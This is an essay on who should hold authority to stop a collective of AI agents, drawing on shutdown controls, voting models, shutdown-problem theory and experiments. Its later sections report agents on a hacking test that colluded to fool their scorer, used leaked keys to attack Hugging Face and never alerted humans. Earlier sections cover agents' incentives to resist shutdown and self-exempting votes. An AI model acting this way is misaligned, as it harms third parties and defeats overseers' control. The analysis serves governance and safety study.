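# Who should hold the authority to halt an autonomous agent collective

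## What it takes to stop a group of AI agents

An agent collective is a group of AI agents that share information or tasks and whose joint effect no single agent controls. One company may have set the agents to work together, as in programming tools where a lead agent hands out subtasks to worker agents, or the agents may belong to different companies and meet on a shared platform. Someone or something has to be able to stop a collective that starts to do damage. Who should hold that authority is a question about power as much as engineering, and it has no settled answer.

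In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a large language model inside other software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a file system, observe the result and repeat. They describe a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects the other, whether a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can read and write. Once agents are linked, the group behaves in ways that no one could fully predict from any single agent's design. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the stronger possibility that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals none of its members has. The problem of stopping a group arises as soon as its activity is spread across more than one place,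 whether or not a super-agent forms.

A halt stops all or part of the collective's activity until someone allows it to resume. Stopping authority is the recognised power to order a halt and have others carry it out. This authority is separate from technical control. An engineer who has the password to shut down a server may not have permission to use it, and a regulator may have the legal right to order a shutdown without access to any machine.

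### Why one switch is not enough

Shutting down an AI agent, unlike closing a word processor, can leave behind things the agent created. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what a single task can create: subtasks on other machines, queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations with outside providers, and copies of credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service).

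In one worked example, an operator takes all the obvious steps to stop an agent and still fails. The agent has made a reservation with a provider and put a message about it in a queue. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees that the process on the local machine has ended. But a worker on another machine then picks up the queued message and turns the reservation into a completed transaction. Deleting that worker would be a poor remedy, since it may also be doing legitimate work for somebody else.

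Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running unsupervised if an operator stops the supervising agent that launched them. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest recursive shutdown, in which the stop signal passes down to every sub-agent, along with fixed lifespans for agents and a limit on how many can run at once.

The standard toolkits for building agents mostly do not provide reliable ways to stop them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks and found that the controls did not fully work in any of them. Five of the six can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up only the branch that had asked for approval, while an action on a parallel branch went ahead, so an operator who then clicked "reject" could be rejecting something that had already happened. In tests with live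 models, this failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate should not be expected in daily use, because on more ordinary tasks the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger the flaw.

The protocols that agents from different makers use to exchange tasks offer no firmer guarantee. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports from their documentation that A2A, which passes tasks between agents, requires an operator to cancel tasks one by one. Under MCP, which connects models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

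Successfully stopping a faulty agent may not prevent damage if other agents have already read its output. Zhan and colleagues built a smart-home service to measure this. A planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a desk lamp, while an independent automation agent ran two other devices and never saw the schedule. When the planner's output was blocked after the assistant had read the schedule, 13 faulty lamp commands still went through per run, the same number as with no intervention. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp but took the assistant out of service. Blocking every device command also protected the lamp, but it prevented the healthy automation agent from controlling its devices. The researchers' system succeeded by recording which agent had read what and cutting off only the affected branches.

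Khan's fix was a gate outside the agent software that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. Zhu and Wang likewise put their barrier at the receiving end, where an action takes effect. Neither design stops an action that takes a route without a barrier.

### Where a halt can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for halting AI agents into "intervention levels", from the physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which agents act. Each level has an intervention owner, the party with technical control of the switch, who need not be the developer or owner of the AI system. A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. For example,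 a network halt can block one address or many, and an infrastructure halt can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

Commercial products for narrower shutdowns already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks the credentials an agent needs and can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Most options for broader shutdowns are still proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes kill-switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips, and Axios describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence.

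In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) sets out who typically controls each point and what keeps running after a halt there. In the table, "deployer" means the firm that puts the agents to work.

| Where the halt acts | Who typically controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a tool or service | Deployer | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already on their way |
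| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with its latest requests already out |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects already produced elsewhere; the logs may be lost too |

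In a collective, a halt can also target the channel through which the agents communicate, which Perez mentions only in a note. No halt at any level recalls a message already sent or reverses a payment.

A single organisation's management can give orders about all its agents. Reid and colleagues observe that when several organisations share a platform under common rules, no one organisation can command all the agents, and that the open internet has no central authority. So whoever orders a halt must first know where the trouble comes from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Feldgoise and colleagues put these questions to policymakers, and each takes time to answer.

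### The five steps of a halt

Halting a group of AI agents is one step in a longer process. Someone or something must first detect the danger and decide to act, then carry out the halt, keep the group stopped, and at some point restart it.

Detection is difficult because the evidence is scattered. When Zhan and colleagues stress-tested their system with 63 agents, it typically reached a decision in under half a second, and the switches confirmed within about 40 milliseconds. This speed made no difference because the logs of what the agents had done arrived tens of seconds late. Only one run in 22 stayed free of faulty actions after the alert. A single overloaded database caused the lag, so better engineering may well remove it.

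Whoever decides whether to halt a collective can stop it when there is no danger (a false halt) or leave it running when there is (a missed halt). Lowering the threshold for halting produces more false halts and fewer missed ones, and false halts can do harm. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can release heat, pressure or gas that the running process held in check. Operators there shut down the plant in a fixed order, and a collective that controls physical equipment may need the same care.

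Executing a halt means getting the order to every machine and service involved. Keeping the collective stopped then requires monitoring anything that might restart it, such as a scheduled job or a new copy of the program. In the July 2026 attack on the Hugging Face platform, newly started agents had rebuilt their message board within two days after OpenAI wiped the old one. For this step, Zhu and Wang propose that a check on a halt return "stopped", "not stopped" or "indeterminate", with silence or a timeout always counted as indeterminate.

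Restarting requires a separate decision about whether the fault is gone and who is entitled to say so. It also carries technical risks. In one framework design that Khan tested, an action completed before a pause ran again when work resumed.

The first three steps fix how much damage a collective does before the halt takes hold. If the harm accumulates at a steady rate, then

harm ≈ harm per minute × (detection time + decision time + execution time).

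Suppose 200 agents each send one wrong payment a minute. Staff notice after 10 minutes, managers take 30 minutes to agree on a halt, and the order takes 2 minutes to reach every machine. In those 42 minutes, the agents send 8,400 wrong payments. Delivering the order twice as fast would prevent 200 of them, while a rule that made the decision instantly would prevent 6,000. If the fault spreads, so that the number of agents sending wrong payments doubles every 10 minutes, the total after 42 minutes is about 50,000. An instant decision would shorten that to 12 minutes and about 3,700 wrong payments.

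Real margins can be much tighter. In the smart-home experiment, when the alert came late, seven faulty lamp commands had typically already gone through, and the next preventable one was 7.6 seconds away. In the main experiments, 1% of stop commands to the busiest site took at least 2.3 seconds. That leaves roughly five seconds for the decision, which is enough time for a program but not for a committee.

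### A switch is a device, stopping is an institution

Decision time depends on who has the right to decide and what they need to know first, and no improvement to the switch will settle either. This is the core of Perez's argument. A switch is a device. Stopping is a practice that also needs rules, offices and people prepared to act, and Perez breaks it down into four questions:

- What is it technically possible to stop, at which point, how fast and with what side effects?
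- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute one?

Being able to stop a group of AI agents doesn't settle whether there are good grounds for stopping it. In June 2026, Anthropic could cut off access to two of its models when the US government ordered it to, but it contested the grounds for the order.

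Perez's simplest example is the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The button was marked, anyone could press it, and the danger was in plain view, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are little evidence of whether the campaign worked, but they show that outcomes can vary widely even when the button works.

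Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases of false information, fraud and similar harms mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while cases involving physical harms or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. This split is less certain than the 80 per cent figure because it depends on the models' judgement of what might have happened. If it is right, a law that only names someone to stop agents would leave that person without the technical means to do so.

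### Three tests and the candidates

Whoever holds stopping authority can fail with it in several ways. Three of them matter most for the choice of holder.

Capture happens when the party that controls the stopping authority uses or withholds it for its own ends. For example, the only manager who can halt a collective might let it keep running despite alarms because their bonus depends on its output.

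Delay means that a halt comes too late because detection, decision or execution takes too long. For example, a board with the power to stop a group of trading agents might not meet until the morning after the losses.

Self-exemption occurs when whoever has the authority to order a halt finds reasons why it does not apply to them. For example, an agent votes to suspend all payments, then completes its own because it reasons that a half-finished transfer would do more harm.

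The agents themselves could decide to stop through discussion, a vote or an agreed internal procedure, which is called a deliberative halt. A tripwire, an external mechanism, could instead halt the system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. The authority could also rest with the operators who supervise the agents and the companies that run them, or with a government. Several of these could share it, so that one party may order the halt and another must agree before work resumes.

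## Letting the agents decide to stop themselves

A deliberative halt leaves the decision to the agents doing the work. When one of them notices a problem, for example that the group has paid the same invoice forty times, it alerts the others and sends them its evidence, such as the payment records and the instructions behind them. The agents discuss whether the evidence shows a fault and whether stopping would do more harm than carrying on. Then they vote, and the result binds all of them, including those that voted to continue.

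Software that helps agents agree on a plan or an answer already does much of what they would need to decide on a halt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common voting rules. In a majority vote, the option with more than half the votes wins. Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs the agreement of at least k out of n agents. If a halt needs 8 votes out of 11, it can go ahead even when three agents have crashed or disagree, but any four agents can block it.

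Discussion can also end without a decision. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve agents deliberated as a jury and voted every twelve turns. If three votes in a row changed nobody's position, the software recorded a hung jury. A halt procedure needs a rule for this case, because agents that carry on by default after a hung vote will keep running even when the danger is real.

A vote to stop may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents keep revising their answers as they read one another's reasoning, so they can reach agreement and then lose it. A group that waits for every answer is also only as fast as its slowest member. To reduce the delay, *EMS* (2026) proposes ending the vote as soon as the remaining ballots cannot change the result. In a group of 11 that decides by simple majority, voting could end after the sixth vote to halt.

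Getting every agent to obey a decision to halt is hardest on the open internet, where agents with different owners come and go. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes political and legal institutions for such agents, but concedes that the agents may not comply voluntarily and that enforcement must withstand attempts to evade it. Deciding who gets a vote is also difficult. Ruan reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during one study. If a halt needed a majority of registered agents, it would fail even with the support of every active one. Counting only active agents would let anyone able to start enough new ones outvote the rest.

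### The case for a deliberative halt

Agents are often the first to detect a problem. An agent can tell what it has just done without waiting for logs, unlike the monitoring system that Zhan and colleagues tested, and it can notice a strange message from another agent as soon as the message arrives.

Agents can probably also decide faster than people, though this depends on how long they talk. The jury discussions typically ran for 36 to 84 turns, which would take three to seven minutes at an assumed five seconds a turn. That is much faster than the 30 minutes managers took in the payments example, but far too slow for the smart-home experiment, where only about five seconds were available. A single round of votes with no discussion might just fit in that time.

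The best argument for deliberation is that agents can recognise a danger nobody planned for. An automatic limit catches only what its designers thought to measure. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that people who monitor an AI system for dangerous behaviour may not know what to look for, especially if the system tries to avoid detection. An agent that reads other agents' messages could object to a plan to deceive a customer even if no measured quantity had exceeded its limit.

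### Eleven agents take a vote

Suppose that a collective has 11 agents, and that each votes to halt with probability 0.7 when there is danger. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least k agents vote to halt is

P(k) = sum over i from k to 11 of C(11, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(11−i),

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of 11. A simple majority of six then halts the collective 92% of the time, which is much better than the 70% that one agent would manage alone. This is the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows. The theorem does not cover stricter rules. If a halt needs 8 of the 11 votes, it happens only 57% of the time.

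Now suppose that the agents are not independent. With probability 0.8 they all vote as one, like a single agent that is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they vote separately. The simple majority falls to

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.74.

So ten extra agents raise the chance of a halt from 70% to only 74%. The table also includes false halts, assuming each agent votes to halt 10% of the time when nothing is wrong.

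| Votes needed to halt | Halts in danger, independent votes | Halts in danger, voting as one 80% of the time | False halts, independent votes | False halts, voting as one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | over 99.9% | 76% | 69% | 22% |
| 6 of 11 | 92% | 74% | 0.03% | 8% |
| 8 of 11 | 57% | 67% | under 0.001% | 8% |

When agents make errors independently, a simple majority vote almost eliminates false halts. Correlated errors weaken this protection most, and they also make the choice of voting rule matter much less. Even if a single vote could stop the collective, it would still miss about 24% of dangers, because all 11 agents miss them.

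### Language models make the same mistakes

How closely real agents resemble the second case depends on how often language models err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

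effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The panel got 72% of the items right, hardly more than its best single member. Independent voters with the same error rates would have got about 94% right. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

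Eleven agents with the same correlation would also be worth about 2.2 votes. If 0.39 replaces 0.8 in the voting example, the simple majority halts the collective 84% of the time, roughly midway between the two cases above. The 84% is probably too high for a collective built from copies of one model, as many are, because Kohli's panel was a mixture of models.

Mixing models seems to help only a little. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families on a set of general questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, when models from different families were paired to judge whether factual claims were true. But the share of false claims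 that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model errs by itself. For two agents that each miss a danger with probability p,

chance that both miss = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p).

If each agent's chance of missing, p, is 0.3, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both miss from about 17% to 14%. Lowering p to 0.2 instead reduces it to 10%. So replacing an agent with a more accurate one can help more than replacing it with one whose errors are less correlated with the other's. But it is hard to do both, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. It also found two models from different companies,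 with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question both got wrong.

Testing agents in pairs will not reveal the full risk that they all fail at once. Chen proved that a vote cannot be right more often than there is at least one member who is right, and that correlations between pairs do not determine how often everyone fails. All 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate from pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen cases are few, and none of these experiments asked models to spot a danger in a running collective. Still, models that misread the same sentences and fail the same mathematics problems would probably also make correlated errors when deciding whether to stop.

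### Why an agent may vote against its own halt

The arithmetic above assumes that each agent votes honestly on what it sees. An agent with an unfinished task may have reason to vote against the halt regardless of what it sees, because halting would keep it from finishing.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it may be unsure what that is.

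Say the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot thinks +10 has a 60% chance. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a sensible human allows the action only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general,

incentive to wait = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

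where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the robot's expectation.

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting to let a human switch it off. If it also thinks the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so it does better to disable the switch. Sometimes it is right to do so. For example, a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car should not have a stop button. In other cases the robot is overconfident. Designers can make a robot less certain of its goal, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

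In a deliberative halt, the agents have no human to defer to. An agent deciding alone can only act or stop, and it will stop only if it already expects its action to do harm. It could defer to its fellow agents instead, but that helps only if their votes carry information it lacks. Copies of the same model looking at the same evidence will mostly reach the same conclusion, which makes the vote less reliable and gives each agent less reason to respect it. Sharing evidence before the vote may not fix this, since *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that giving either side more information can make an AI system defer less as well as more.

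In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. The theorems concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The proofs assume, among other things, that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

- If the agent prefers to keep running, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers to be off, it will try to cause the press. This holds when the agent has no objection to tampering with the button as such.
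- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of a short run with a long one, and the agent can be neutral about at most six of them.
- An agent patient enough to give up some progress now for more later will also give up progress now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will pay.

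When a collective votes on whether to stop, each agent has some control over the shutdown. The last theorem suggests that a patient agent might spend effort before the vote on winning over other agents or weakening the rule. Language models have resisted shutdown in some tests, but the theorems do not depend on that evidence.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much follows, arguing that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and that an agent that cares what people want will not be indifferent to ignoring it. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat what it has found but drops it when told to. This reply is good when an operator orders the halt. It is much weaker for a deliberative halt, in which some agent must raise the alarm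 before anyone has asked it to stop, and the others hear the request only from a fellow agent.

Thornley (2025) proposed agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, and so have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent can perform worse than an ordinary one. In a small game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five and brings a second coin within reach, the agent chooses at random between the short and long games, and so collects fewer coins. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with a deliberative halt, because Thornley wants agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button, while a collective that stops itself needs members that will press it when they see danger.

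### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the main goal of shutting itself down. It would do useful work only if it failed to do so.

To keep the system from stopping at once, the designers place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed software environments that limit what a program can reach. They make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can break out and reach the shutdown button just outside it. For example, the button could be a web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it. If the system ever gained free access to the internet, it would visit the page and stop.

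Conitzer sets out the assumptions under which this approach would prevent a dangerous AI system from ever being built. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities must grow gradually enough that a slightly weaker system triggers the button before a dangerous one exists. The system must also really pursue the goal it was given. Finally, people must stop building stronger systems after a shutdown. They might instead strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on, which Conitzer says would make the safeguard pointless. So even when an AI system wants to stop, someone else decides whether to restart it.

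The design also fits a collective poorly because it responds to the ability of a single system, while a collective of ordinary agents can do damage by sending thousands of wrong payments. Giving these agents a vote on shutdown would not help either, because they would stop work at the first opportunity. Conitzer also worries that, before shutting down, a system might create other AI systems to make sure it stays off.

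### What agents did when they could vote to remove each other

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests how agents use the power to make binding rules about their own removal. In the experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when these run out it leaves the game permanently, which Rehm counts as starvation.

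In the self-governing version, the agents discuss possible laws after each harvest and write them as short computer programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the agents its effects, and the agents then decide by majority vote. If a law passes, the software applies it in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or exile a member. In the comparison version, the agents can fish and talk but cannot make laws.

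Rehm varied how much the lake could supply. Under abundance it could yield 50 units a round, and the group needed 35. The yield shrank to 32.5 in a middle condition and to 28 under fatal scarcity. Because 28 units were enough for only four agents, the group had to find other resources, exile somebody or let somebody starve. Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight language models. A run succeeded if the group lasted all twelve rounds without starvation, and exile did not count as starvation.

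Under abundance, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%. Even this gain is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. In the middle condition, the success rate was 5% with or without self-government. Under fatal scarcity, it was 2.5% (one run in 40) with self-government and zero without.

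The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced the group, but they almost always voted them down. Across all three conditions, laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled made up 17% of proposals, and fewer than 2% of them passed. Under fatal scarcity, agents that such a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, while agents it would spare voted for it 18% of the time. The only successful run came after an agent proposed to exile four members, including itself, and three of the four agreed.

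Removing the vote did not solve the problem. When one agent could pass laws alone, every exile law passed, but the success rate under fatal scarcity rose only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. Letting the agents reason at greater length raised the rate to 27.5%, as did giving them a shared reserve of 100 units at the start, which mostly made exile unnecessary.

Rehm then held one exile law fixed and varied a short note on the ballot. Under fatal scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal with no note, 91% with one sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a sentence telling them to act in their own interest. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so the notes changed how they voted much more than whether they saw a moral problem.

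This is a serious weakness for a deliberative halt, because whoever writes the agents' instructions could capture the vote with one sentence, without changing the voting rule. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, also tended to exempt itself. It voted for its own proposed law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for exile, and 3% of the time when it named the law's author. Exile is harsher than a halt, which is temporary and can apply to everyone equally. Agents might therefore accept a halt more readily, but a fishing game with five players is not enough evidence to tell.

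A collective may be readier to adopt a rule that will stop it under stated conditions than to vote for a halt once the danger has arrived, so the vote may be better used to set such rules in advance. Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied only the timing of the removal. When the ballot named an agent for immediate removal, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody, 55% were in favour, even though most voters described the removal in their own words. The software in Rehm's game then carried out the rule without a second vote.

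## What agents have done when stopping was up to them

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack anyone, and no one at OpenAI stopped them for more than a week. The agents could have stopped at any point, so the incident accidentally tested whether a collective would stop on its own.

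The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was written outside OpenAI. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent each other. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

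### From a hacking test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to see the most its models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

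On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there, and it became their message board. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had found its flag. But the agents believed the program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some thought that data held by Hugging Face might show how it worked.

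On 10 July, an agent came across valid, publicly available access keys to Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the other agents. The next morning, agents got into Hugging Face's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

### Few agents objected, and none told a human

Nobody knows how many agents objected. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes two agents that quit, one of which called the break-in "clearly unethical", and a message from an agent that declined to take part. OpenAI also says some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The two accounts may describe some of the same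 agents, so adding up the cases could count some agents twice.

The participation figures give only an upper limit on how many agents chose not to join the attack. If more than 90% of 533 agents joined, at most 53 did not, and some of those may have been busy with their own tasks. Of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, about 500 never joined, but most of them were probably not on the board when the attack peaked.

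There is better evidence on whether agents thought of telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents, less than 0.5%, considered it, and none did it. One dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead. After seeing a private key in some logs, one called for urgent containment on the board, where the agents carrying out the attack could read it. Neither account describes any agent proposing that the whole group stop.

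The investigators could have missed a few such proposals. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for ethical hesitation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The agreed scope ended on 13 July and excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and whether they would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had more than 90% of the board's activity for the period, so a large dispute over whether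 to continue would have been hard to miss.

### Why the agents carried on

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
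| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these motives came from the test. The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

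The second half of that excuse is a particular problem for a collective that is supposed to stop itself. If agents treat others' participation as a reason to take part, each one that joins makes it easier for the next to join. An agent with doubts sees hundreds of others carrying on and can't tell how many of them had the same doubts. The models in Kohli's panel made correlated errors even though they answered separately. Agents on a shared board can also talk each other out of a correct judgement.

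In at least one case, an agent planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other agents, because about 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI is also now training models to stop safely when a task turns out to be broken. So the 90% participation rate describes one model under unusually permissive conditions,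 and better training and instructions might lower it a great deal.

### The agents already had words for stopping

Within days, the agents had developed conventions for managing shared work, including HOLD, VETO and STOP messages and the idea that a piece of work had an owner whose permission others needed. These conventions were an improvised form of deliberative halt, and they sometimes worked.

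In the clearest case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get in), so it asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack, vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it.

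A single objection was enough because the agent had asked before acting. No agent put the attack itself to the board in that way. Giving every agent a permanent veto over everything would create a different problem. If each of 700 agents raised a false alarm with a probability of only 0.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false halt would be

1 − 0.995^700 ≈ 97%.

A one-veto rule is therefore better suited to a single proposal in a small team than to the whole activity of a large collective.

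Many holds had nothing to do with preventing harm. One of the attack's coordinators asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and at least one agent reasoned that it should respect the request and wait for a "GO". Another agent gained access to a cloud service, noted that there was no hold on using it, and took that as permission to explore.

Other agents ignored holds or made them meaningless. One agent complained on the board that another had disregarded its group's requests to pause. Another put a higher-stakes plan to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. A different team did much better when the owner of a shared file disappeared. A teammate hesitated to replace the file without permission, checked how the group had handled an earlier absence, and announced a countdown. It acted only when nobody objected, and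 the owner thanked it on returning.

The agents were quickest to stop when they were at risk themselves. On 9 July, one of them volunteered for an experiment that could crash its own run, then went silent. Within ten minutes, others had declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment, and agents became much more cautious about similar ones. That evening, an agent called off another experiment after several volunteers had stopped posting. The collective could therefore notice harm to its own members and their work, warn others and change course within minutes, but Wijk and colleagues found no comparable response to the damage to Hugging Face.

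### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents ended their own runs for the benefit of the group. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but might teach the others how to cheat. Wijk and colleagues saw several cases in which volunteers crashed, broke or ended their own runs while passing useful information to the board.

This was partly organised. A leading coordinator told agents with plenty of computing budget left to recruit agents that had nearly used theirs up. One volunteer received permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The second agent then decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

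Many volunteers had little to lose because they had already seen their flag by using the shortcut and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Even so, one agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give up its chance. After others urged it to sacrifice itself, it reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero and agreed. The investigators found this case late and do not know how it ended.

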